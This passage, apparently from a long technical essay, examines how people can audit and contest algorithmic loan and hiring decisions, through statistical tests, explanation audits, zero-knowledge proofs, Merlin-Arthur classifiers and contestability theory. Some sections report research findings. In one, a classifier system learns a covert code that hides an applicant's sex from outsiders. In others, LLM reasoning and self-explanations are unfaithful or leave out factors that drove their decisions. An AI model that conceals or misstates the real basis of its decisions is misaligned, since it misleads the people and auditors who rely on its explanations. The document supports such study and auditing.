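Since the numerator is at least 1, the filter must report at least ten features or none, so it can never report postcodes for a lender that uses only three features. It is better suited to genetics. In Watson and Wright's simulation with 1,000 features, of which 60 mattered, their own test was more powerful than the filter when the features were independent, but less powerful when neighbouring features were strongly correlated.

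### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the features to be accounted for include a continuous quantity, such as exact income, no test of conditional independence can be both valid and useful for all data. If a test has a type I error rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent, its power is at most 5% against every distribution in which they are not. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting an effect at random 5% of the time.

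*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why conditional independence is hard to test. In the example, the thirtieth decimal place of a number C influences both A and B. A and B are independent given C, but anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will see a strong connection between them that C does not seem to explain. For any real dependence between A and B given C, there is some hidden pattern of this kind that a given test could not distinguish from it.

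The theorem does not apply if the other features take only a few values, because the analyst can then compare people within groups, as with the lender's marks. Dividing exact incomes into bands does not fully solve the problem. People in flagged postcodes may earn less than others in the same band, and the analyst would then wrongly attribute the effect of their lower income to the postcode.

Practical tests therefore rely on assumptions about the data. For the generalised covariance measure, the analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. Shah and Peters show that this test is valid, under mild further conditions, if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Methods that use knockoffs assume that the analyst knows, or can estimate well, how the features relate to one another. This assumption is easier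 to defend when there are many records without known outcomes, such as a lender's records of applicants it refused. Watson and Wright acknowledge that their test may have no power, or too many false positives, if the knockoffs or the model are poor.

These assumptions fail in ordinary data too. He and colleagues traced the false positives of a popular family of tests to errors in estimating averages given Z. Adjusting the tests to detect more kinds of dependence also tended to produce more false positives. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports that all the tests it compared controlled type I error on difficult benchmarks when given "oracle" information that analysts normally have to estimate. In other settings, several failed to control this error or lost much of their power. An expert who reports a significant effect of postcodes should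 therefore also show how well the method works on artificial data that resemble the lender's.

### Confidence intervals for average SHAP values

A conditional independence test assesses whether a feature is relevant, but doesn't measure how informative it is, as *Conditional independence testing* (2019) points out. To rank features by importance, analysts often average their SHAP values over many people, usually ignoring the signs so that positive and negative values don't cancel out. In the loan example with independent marks, the SHAP value of the postcode mark averages exactly zero over all applicants, while its absolute value averages 0.25.

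Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show how to calculate confidence intervals for such averages. They estimate

θₚ = E|φ(X)|ᵖ

where φ(X) is a feature's SHAP value for a randomly chosen person. With p = 1 this is the average absolute value, and with p = 2 the average square.

The SHAP values here explain the true average outcome for people with given features, which nobody knows exactly, rather than the lender's model. If the outcome is repayment, the interval describes how repayment varies with postcodes, regardless of how the lender uses them. If the outcome is the lender's decision and the records include every feature the lender used, the true average is the lender's rule, and the interval should settle around 0.25.

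When an analyst trains a model and averages its SHAP values, the model's errors bias the average. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid only if those errors shrink faster than is generally possible as the sample size n grows. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the main effect of the errors. With these terms, the error in the SHAP values only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a rate at which 16 times as much data halves the error, although certain combinations of errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The analyst must also estimate the SHAP values on separate data.

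The intervals also require that the mixed records used to calculate SHAP values could belong to real people. This fails if everyone with arrears has a low income. When p = 1, the usual mathematics doesn't work at zero, because the absolute value has a sharp corner there. Many people may have a value of exactly zero, since a feature may not be predictive for them. The researchers replace the corner with a smooth curve that becomes sharper as the sample grows, and assume that not too many people have values just above or below zero. For a feature that is irrelevant to everyone, they recommend setting a minimum width, which makes the interval valid but wider than necessary.

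All of these guarantees hold as the sample grows, but they do not specify how large it must be. The experiments do not show what size is enough, because they test how accurately the method learns individual SHAP values, not how often the intervals contain the true average. On artificial data with five features, the mean squared error of the corrected method fell from 0.68 with 500 records to 0.14 with 20,000, while that of an uncorrected version fell from 1.75 to 0.29. The comparison favors the corrected version, which used all the data for both stages of the estimation while the uncorrected one split them. Reusing the data also departs from the theory, which assumes separate samples. The work is a useful advance for researchers, but an expert witness would need to check the intervals on realistic data before relying on them.

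### From the group to the applicant

Suppose an association proves beyond reasonable doubt that the lender's decisions depend on postcodes. If the three marks are independent, two thirds of the people refused in flagged postcodes would have received a loan without the postcode mark. The applicant with three marks belongs to the other third, so she would still have been refused, even though the association's evidence is correct. Even Fisher's exact test, whose null hypothesis concerns every individual record, can show only that the postcode matters for at least one person.

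The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that the lender ignores postcodes. Suppose another lender has 10,000 applicants, half of them in flagged postcodes, and counts a flagged postcode only against the self-employed, who make up 2% of all applicants. Applicants in flagged postcodes are otherwise like those elsewhere.

| Applicants | Refused in flagged postcodes | Refused elsewhere | Difference | p-value |
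|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 points | 0.00002 |
| Everyone else | 1,470 of 4,900 (30%) | 1,470 of 4,900 (30%) | 0 points | 1 |
| All | 1,530 of 5,000 (30.6%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 0.6 points | 0.51 |

The postcode doubles the refusal rate of the self-employed, but the difference almost disappears when averaged over all applicants. A test of the overall refusal rates has only about 10% power, and the analyst would need about 184,000 applicants to reach 80%. The conditional predictive impact has a similar weakness, because it also averages over all applicants and 98% of the records would contribute nothing to it.

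More data would not help if the effects cancelled out. Among another 200 applicants, such as pensioners, the lender might favour flagged postcodes as much as it penalises them among the self-employed. Overall refusal rates would then be the same for flagged and unflagged postcodes. According to He and colleagues, the generalised covariance measure averages in this way, so it can miss a dependence that changes direction from one group to another.

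An association can look for such effects by testing groups separately, but it should choose the groups before seeing the results or correct for the number of groups it tests. If it tested 50, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.001, which the result for the self-employed would easily meet.

A conditional test can also miss the effect of postcodes when another feature contains the same information. If the records list the bank branch that serves each postcode, and the branch reveals whether the postcode is flagged, neither feature adds anything once the analyst accounts for the other. Testing each alone would find no effect for either, even if the lender refused people because of where they lived. The analyst has to replace the two together, which Watson and Wright's method allows.

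A regulator with access to the model can test individual refusals instead of relying on averages. It can change the postcode, and the branch if necessary, on each refused applicant's record and run the model again. If flagged postcodes never help the self-employed, about 30 of the 60 refused in those areas would now get a loan, and the regulator would know who they were. A single changed decision would disprove a claim that the model ignores where people live.

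## Checking an explanation supplied by the decision maker

Most refused applicants cannot test the lender's model and have to rely on the explanation the lender gives them. The lender usually wants its decision to stand, so it has a reason to choose an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge over one that reveals a mistake or an illegal use of postcodes.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations of this kind cannot settle a dispute. Unlike engineers debugging their own model, a bank that has refused a customer does not want the most informative explanation. There is also no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, only different ways of summarising how the model behaves. The bank chooses among these when it selects the explanation method, its settings, the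 reference distribution and the model itself. It can therefore pick a convenient explanation, and nobody can show that another one is correct.

Their experiments show that a bank can choose among many explanations. On the German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for a second. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP values for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels. Whoever runs a model can also make explanation software produce misleading results.

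As the loan example has already shown, a lender can also leave out the postcode without lying, by citing only low income and arrears.

The argument is convincing for feature attributions, because reasonable methods disagree and none is the correct one. It is weaker for claims about what the model does with particular records, which are either true or false. A lender that has to list every pair of changes that would have led to a loan can't choose which pairs to report. A court could also fix the method and its settings before the lender runs it. In both cases, somebody still has to check that the lender complied.

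Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly. *XAudit* (2022) gives some reason to use the explanations, since in its experiments they substantially reduced the number of queries an audit needed. But it assumes the explanations are correct, and a suspicious examiner wants to check whether they are.

### What applicants can check by themselves

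*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the decision maker to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their shoes. A rejected guest can check that she is wearing the shoes he mentioned and that his reason fits his decision, but she can't tell whether he turns away everyone who wears them.

A single explained decision provably cannot expose a false explanation. A refusal shows only how the lender treats one record, and half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted features would refuse that record. An explanation that cites one of these rules fits everything the applicant can see, whether or not the lender used that rule.

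Several people can check an explanation better by comparing their results. Suppose the law forbids lenders to use postcodes, and two applicants have the same low income and no arrears. The lender refuses the one in a flagged postcode and accepts the other. No rule based only on income and arrears could do this, so the lender must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such records an incoherent pair and prove that at least one pair exists whenever a model's decisions depend on forbidden features. The two records must match on every permitted feature, and the model must always return the same decision for the same record.

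The applicant with three marks can't be part of an incoherent pair herself, because the lender refuses everyone with a low income and arrears. She would have to find one among other people's results.

Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combination of sex and marital status. They took 50 people whose records they had not used in training and gave each person the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn. The decision changed in 4.25% of these tests, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

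An outsider would need about 107 tests to find a pair with 99% confidence when replacing all four features, and about 1,704 when replacing only sex and marital status. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. Since real applicants rarely match on every permitted feature, an association would usually have to submit invented applications, and an online service could block it for sending too many. If the association finds no pair, the lender may still be using a forbidden feature that changes few decisions.

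### Why an audit can need millions of applicants

An association could also collect many people's decisions and explanations and check whether they agree. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people this takes. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold. For example, the region for "low income and arrears, therefore refusal" is all applicants with low income and arrears. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share γ of the people in its region, and the auditor wants to know what share of explanations are bad.

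To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people from the same region. The number of applicants required therefore depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, however cleverly the auditor uses the data. They also describe an audit that succeeds with a number of applicants on the order of

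1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations.

The loan example shows why the number of applicants needed grows with the number of features. The earlier test requires 59 cases without a counterexample. To apply it to "low income and arrears, therefore refusal", an auditor needs 59 people who have both a low income and arrears. A quarter of applicants have both, so the auditor needs about 236 applicants. If another lender's explanation listed ten independent conditions, each met by half of all applicants, only one applicant in 1,024 would meet them all, and the auditor would need about 60,000 applicants. With 20 such conditions, the auditor would need about 62 million.

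The regions can be even smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset with d features in which the records lie on three nested spheres and the model classifies the middle one differently. They consider explanations that use a straight boundary near a person's record, as LIME does. For anyone on the outer sphere, such an explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is one person in 1.2 billion when there are 20 features.

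Real data may be less difficult than this, and the researchers expect that auditors can check Anchors rules on tables with few features. Their results do not cover SHAP, which does not define a region. They stress that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since accurate explanations can still mislead. An expert who can submit invented records to the model avoids the main problem, because they can easily create 59 records that meet all 20 conditions. Access to the model therefore helps much more than additional applicants would.

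### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

A lender may refuse such access because its model is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use such proofs for LIME explanations. In a loan case, their procedure would work like this:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model's weights but ties the lender to them, because it cannot later find other weights that fit. The lender also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
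2. The applicant submits her record with a random number. The lender adds a secret random number to which it committed earlier, and the sum determines the altered records that LIME will use, so neither side can choose them.
3. The lender runs the model on all these records, calculates the explanation, and produces a proof that it did so correctly with the committed model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

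Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes much longer than doing it, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. For example, their proof shows only that the lender's weighted sum is close to the best one, which takes less work than repeating LIME's search for it.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 altered records per explanation. For neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a large server and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 kilobytes in size. This is fast enough for a bank that refuses a few hundred people a day. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the paper does not report these figures for larger ones.

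LIME can be uninformative if every similar record leads to the same decision. In the loan example, every record that differs from the applicant's by one mark is also refused. A variant called BorderLIME looks for a nearby record with a different decision and explains the model's behaviour around that record. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes to produce, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent version of ordinary LIME.

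The proof guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's weighted sum describes the model well. It also doesn't cover how the lender trained the model, which would require a separate proof. Somebody contesting a decision might find it more useful if the lender proved the model's decisions on her own record and a few edited versions, such as one without the arrears and the postcode. This should take less computation, since a LIME proof already covers 300 altered records.

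A later paper, *ZK-Value* (2026), uses the technique to prove Shapley values for a model's training records. These values measure how much each record contributes to the model. They could matter in a dispute about training data, but they do not explain a refusal.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the explanation into the decision. Its system has three programs. Merlin selects a few features from a record and passes them to Arthur, which has to classify the person from these features alone. Morgana selects features from the same record to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur is not told which program sent the features and may answer "Don't know".

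Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. The researchers demonstrated this with census data. They trained the system to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Merlin could show only one feature, and it showed education for men and working hours for women. Arthur could then infer the person's sex from which feature it received, but an outsider would have seen only an explanation about education or working hours.

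Morgana can exploit such a code by showing Arthur a woman's education. When Arthur had to withstand Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. With a higher penalty, Merlin hid the person's sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system no longer discriminated.

An outsider can measure two error rates. The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of people whom Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's features. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share whom Arthur misclassifies because of Morgana. Both use the class with the higher error. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

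precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Precision here is the probability that somebody who shares the features Merlin showed belongs to the same class, averaged over everyone. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and α is Morgana's success at finding convincing features relative to Merlin's. The last quantity, κ, is large if some features are spread over many people in one class but concentrated in a few people in the other. Morgana can then fool Arthur about only those few, so ε_s is small even if the features are uninformative.

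If both error rates are 5% and κ, α and B are all 1, the precision is at least 90%. Raising κ to 6 lowers the guarantee to 71%. Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset, which is the main weakness of the method. In tests on handwritten digits, the bound calculated by assuming moderate κ and α never exceeded the measured precision, but it became very loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

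The system could work perfectly for the lender's rule. Merlin would show two marks for every refusal and two missing marks for every approval, and Morgana could never find a misleading pair. The features shown would always be enough to determine the decision. But Merlin could still show this applicant her income and arrears and leave out her postcode.

An auditor can run their own Morgana to measure soundness. With 14 features there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven, so the auditor can try them all. With larger records, the auditor's Morgana has to be about as powerful as the lender's Merlin. The method cannot check an existing black box, so the lender must have built its system to use it. Informative features also need not be causes. For example, when the census records included marital status, Merlin could use it to communicate a person's sex.

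*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same approach to concepts instead of pixels, which could make the features Merlin shows easier to understand.

### Reasons written by a language model

An employer that screens job applications with a large language model can ask the model to explain a rejection, but someone has to check the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

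Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every possible record to find exactly where its decisions changed. Then they asked the model how a record would have to differ to get the other result, and tested its answer in a new conversation.

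On the income task, the suggested change worked in 97% of cases on average, but it was usually larger than necessary. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 2.9% of the time. When explicitly asked for the smallest change, they found it 14.9% of the time, but only 36% of their suggestions on the income task worked. A rejected applicant who asked what had made the difference could therefore be told about a change that would reverse the decision but is too large to show what mattered, or a more specific change that would not reverse it.

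Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten openly available models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change how the model itself classified them. Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the classification. Asking a model to identify its key reasons first made the edits match human reasons more closely, but fewer of them changed the classification, so an explanation can become more plausible while becoming less accurate.

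Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. Both studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so an employer using a newer model would have to test it separately.

Other research is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's decisions with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best-performing models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants and made them more confident, although how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the questions. These results show that self-written reasons contain useful information on average, but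 the reasons for a particular rejection may still be false.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't necessarily make it more trustworthy than reasons given afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without any planted hints to mislead the models. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely. Earlier studies reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggest that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so an employer can't rely on a good result for another model or task.

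*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from the reasons it gives, and applies the test to hiring, university admissions and loans. The loan test uses 2,500 artificial applications. The researchers change one factor at a time, count how many decisions change in each direction, and correct for the number of factors tested. They report a factor if it has a significant effect but the model rarely mentions it. For example, adding a flagged postcode might turn 60 approvals into refusals and 25 refusals into approvals. If the postcode had no overall effect, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in a thousand tests. If the model had never mentioned postcodes, its explanations would therefore be incomplete.

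### What each kind of access permits

The table assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same record and that the outsider is dealing with the version that made the decision.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation | The facts it cites match the applicant's record and fit the decision | Whether the lender used the stated rule |
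| One explanation with a zero-knowledge proof | The committed model and the stated method produced the explanation | Whether the method describes the model well |
| Limited queries | One incoherent pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature; 59 random runs without a counterexample show, with 95% confidence, that a rule's precision is at least 95% | Whether there are exceptions that the queries missed |
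| Unlimited queries | How the model decides every case, if there are few possible records; otherwise the precision of any rule, to any chosen margin | Very rare exceptions, and whether the program read a feature that made no difference |
| Full model | Which features the program read, and any guarantee that a solver can prove | Guarantees for models too large for a solver, and how the lender arrived at the model |
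| Full model and training data | Whether a feature helps to predict the outcome, and how the model changes if the expert retrains it without that feature | Which of several accurate explanations to prefer, and whether the lender should have used the feature |

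## What a person must show to overturn a decision

Suppose the applicant's expert gets full access to the lender's model and shows that any two of her three marks were enough for a refusal. This explanation is true, causal and exact, but the lender can accept all of it and still refuse her.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what else she would need. They assume that the lender has a purpose, such as lending to people who will repay, and ask when she could show that the refusal was wrong by that standard.

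### Wrong about her, or wrong about people like her

The lender would like to know whether she would repay the loan, but it can't observe this in advance. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision, d*, matches this fact, so the lender should lend to her exactly when y is 1. ("Normative" refers here to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is morally good.)

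In practice the lender has to rely on the probability that somebody with her features repays, p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). It chooses a threshold τ and accepts that some of its decisions will turn out badly. The epistemically correct decision, d(x), is to lend if p(x) is above τ and to refuse otherwise. The lender doesn't know p(x) either, so it applies the model's estimate, p̂, to the features in its records, x̃, which may contain errors. The actual decision, d̂(x̃), is to lend if p̂(x̃) is above τ.

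A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). Either can be true without the other. Suppose a lender's threshold for approving a loan is a 60% chance of repayment, and it refuses an applicant. If 70% of people with her true features repay, the refusal is epistemically contestable, even if she would have defaulted. If only 50% of them repay, the refusal is not epistemically contestable, but it is still normatively contestable if she would have repaid.

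Freiesleben and colleagues regard a normative error as the stronger ground for a challenge. A refused borrower can rarely prove one because, without the loan, she cannot show that she would have repaid it. Proof is more realistic when the decision concerns something that has already happened, such as whether a student cheated in an exam. Similarly, a driver whose account Uber blocked for suspected fraud might be able to prove that the trips were genuine.

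There are also two weaker findings, about people similar to the applicant. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about at least one record within a small distance ε of hers. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimated probability is wrong for at least one such record, even if all the decisions are right. Neither finding gives the lender much reason to change its decision about her, because almost every model is wrong about somebody.

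### Explanations that conflict with common sense

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can contest a decision by comparing an explanation with what they know about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues found a suitable case when they trained a decision tree on the German credit data. The tree refused somebody who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved a loan of 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for slightly more money should make anyone a better risk. (The tree classified only 68% of its test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

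A conflict of this kind shows that the model has made a mistake, but not that the mistake was about the person contesting the decision. The paper proves this for three kinds of explanation, even assuming that her intuitions are correct.

The intuition relevant to counterfactual explanations is that very similar people should get the same decision. If a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved a nearly identical record, and the same decision is correct for both, then one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the refusal.

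The paper illustrates this with an imaginary world in which each person has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of repayment equals x. The threshold is 0.5 and "similar" means less than 0.1 apart. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve everyone above 0.5. Consider a person at 0.20 and a counterfactual at 0.26. (The paper puts the counterfactual at 0.25, where the estimate only equals the threshold and the model would still refuse.)

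| | Person at 0.20 | Counterfactual at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Lend |

The model's mistake is that it would lend to somebody almost identical to the person it refused. She can truthfully complain about the difference, but if the lender corrected the mistake, it would refuse them both.

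LIME can give a negative weight to a feature that intuitively should only ever help, as a higher income usually does. If the weighted sum's average squared error in fitting the model is smaller than the variance of its income term, and LIME varies the features independently, a negative weight on income implies only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby. In the same imaginary world, the estimate for a person at x = 0.6 is 0.8, and it falls as x rises although the true probability increases, yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

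The result for Anchors is less convincing. It concerns people who believe certain facts are enough to justify a loan. Suppose anyone whose savings exceed the loan should get it, and Anchors finds the rule "low income and arrears, therefore refusal" with 95% precision for records close to the applicant's. If more than 5% of those records have low income, arrears and savings above the loan, the model must be wrongly refusing at least one of them.

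But the theorem assumes that the principle about savings is correct and applies to the applicant. If so, the principle is sufficient reason to give her the loan, and she can say this without mentioning Anchors. The paper's counterexample avoids this conclusion only by using a person to whom the principle does not apply. The difficulty for anyone making this argument is proving that the principle has no exceptions, and an explanation of the model cannot help with that.

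### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that concern the individual person's case. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models make different predictions about the same person. It arises because engineers must make choices that the data do not settle, such as the type of model, its settings and the random numbers that start the training. Statisticians call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

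Suppose the lender had learned its rule from data. It now repeats the training with other reasonable choices until it has 100 equally good models, and 20 of them approve the applicant. The paper proves that

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

With 20 approvals and 80 refusals, the right-hand side is about 20%. If approving the loan is correct, the 80 models that refuse her are wrong; otherwise, the 20 that approve her are wrong. Either way, at least 20% of the models are wrong about her.

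This 20% is the probability that the lender's way of building models, if repeated, would produce one that gets her case wrong. The theorem does not give the probability that her refusal was wrong. The lender has already picked a model, and that model refused her. If refusing her was correct, the chance that this decision was wrong is zero, however many other models disagree. If the lender had picked one of the 20 models that approve her, the same calculation would have given 20% for the approval.

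The bound also cannot exceed 50%, because the smaller of two shares never does. So a person cannot use disagreement between models alone to show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right.

The calculation assumes that the applicant's record is accurate and that the lender picked its model at random from the possible ones, with no good reason to prefer it. The estimate is also uncertain. If 20 of 100 models approve her, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. Small samples tend to understate the disagreement among models. If half of all possible models approved her, the smaller group in a sample of ten, whether approvals or denials, would average only 38% of the models.

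Agreement among the models does not prove a decision correct either. All 100 learn from the same data and may share a mistake, so the bound can be zero even when the refusal is wrong. A lender could also keep the disagreement low by changing only the random numbers and not the type of model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the models at random from all plausible ones, without looking at the applicant's features.

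Their conclusion that this kind of evidence can make a decision indefensible by the lender's own standards seems too strong when only 20 of 100 models would approve the loan. If all the models deserve equal weight, the lender can reply that 80 of them support the refusal. It could even adopt a majority vote as its rule, which would remove the arbitrary choice and refuse her again. With a 50 to 50 split, the lender would have no majority to cite and she could fairly complain that her loan had depended on chance, though the evidence still wouldn't favour lending to her.

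How far the models differ matters as well. If the threshold is 0.5 and they all estimate her probability of repayment to be between 0.49 and 0.51, she is a borderline case, and the lender would lose little on average by approving people like her. If some estimate 0.1 and others 0.9, the lender knows very little about people like her and should find out more before deciding. Either result is a good reason for a human to review the refusal, but not enough to reverse it.

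### Wrong entries and missing evidence

A wrong entry in the records is a simpler ground for overturning a decision. Suppose a person proves that her true features differ from those on record, and the model would approve her application with the true ones. If the model's decisions are correct, as the lender presumably believes, then the refusal was epistemically wrong. The lender could reject this conclusion only by doubting its own model, which would cast doubt on its other refusals too.

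To make this argument, she needs to see her record and find out what the model outputs for a corrected version. The argument fails for the applicant with three marks, since the lender would refuse her even without the arrears, but it would succeed for somebody with arrears and only one other mark.

The remaining ground is overruling evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues' term for facts outside the model's features that would change the epistemically correct decision. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and early drafts of the essay. The loan applicant might show that she has paid rent higher than the loan instalments for ten years without missing a payment. The lender's decision could be correct given only the three marks but incorrect given her rent history as well.

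The philosophical basis for this is Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The paper supports the principle with a theorem showing that if a lender knows the true probabilities with and without the additional evidence, using that evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

The proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and everyone in a group has a 92% chance based on the features the lender usually considers. It lends to all of them and is wrong about the 8% who default. Further evidence then divides the group into two halves, with chances of 99% and 85%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and its share of wrong decisions rises from 8% to 43%.

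The lender may still be better off considering more evidence, because its mistakes can cost less even if it doesn't make fewer of them. A threshold of 90% makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer. If turning away a good customer costs one unit, the extra evidence lowers the average cost of mistakes in this group from 0.72 to 0.47 units per person.

The theorem compares a lender that has the extra evidence about everyone with one that has it about nobody. But in practice, refused applicants will submit only evidence that helps them, and the lender has to allow for what they leave out. The lender also has no model that includes ten years of rent payments, so the applicant has to explain why those payments make her a better risk than her marks suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to a negotiation, and think the lender should be most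 willing to listen when its model is inaccurate or very uncertain about her.

### Unlawful and irrelevant features

The framework judges lenders by their own aims, so it is poorly suited to complaints about those aims or the means of pursuing them. Suppose the law forbids lenders to use postcodes, but people in flagged areas do repay less often. A refusal based partly on postcode can be epistemically correct but illegal. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that data can reflect discrimination and that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they leave these grounds to fairness research.

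A causal explanation can be far more useful than the theorems suggest when the complaint is that a feature was unlawful. Once the lender has corrected the arrears entry, removing the postcode mark would get the applicant the loan. If the law forbids the use of postcodes, she has shown that an illegal factor made the difference. She does not have to prove that she would repay, or that the model's estimate was wrong.

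The lender might argue that a lawful decision could also have been a refusal. Removing the postcode mark treats her as if she lived in an unflagged area, but a lender that had never used postcodes might have set a stricter threshold and refused everyone with even one mark. Rerunning the model cannot settle this, because the answer depends on the remedy the law provides. A court could hold the lender to its existing threshold or order a new decision under a lawful rule, and in both cases the original refusal would no longer stand.

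A complaint that a feature was irrelevant needs different evidence, although applicants may make both complaints at once. Suppose postcodes don't help the lender predict repayment once it knows a person's income and arrears. The correct decision is then the same with or without the postcode mark, yet the model refuses the applicant with it and approves her without it. One of these decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. The theorem on counterfactual explanations leaves the same gap. To close it, she must show that people with a low income and no arrears repay often enough to qualify.

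In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) would put more of this burden on the decision maker. They point out that an explanation can be true without justifying the decision. "We took your age into account" may explain a loan refusal, but under discrimination law the lender would also have to cite an acceptable policy, such as requiring the loan to end before the borrower retires.

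Under one proposal, an appeal would be a formal exchange of arguments that either side can challenge. If a lender asserts that a loan should be refused, the applicant can assert the opposite, and the lender then has to give a reason. If it cites her arrears, she can dispute this with her payment records. The appeal ends when one side has no stronger argument left. The applicant would not have to guess the lender's reasons at the start, but someone would still have to decide in advance which arguments count as stronger.

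### Enough for a review

An applicant may not need to prove her whole case at once. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence sufficient to trigger a review. They use the second, lower standard, which requires a serious possibility of error. An explanation that conflicts with common sense could sometimes meet it, even though it proves only that the model errs somewhere.

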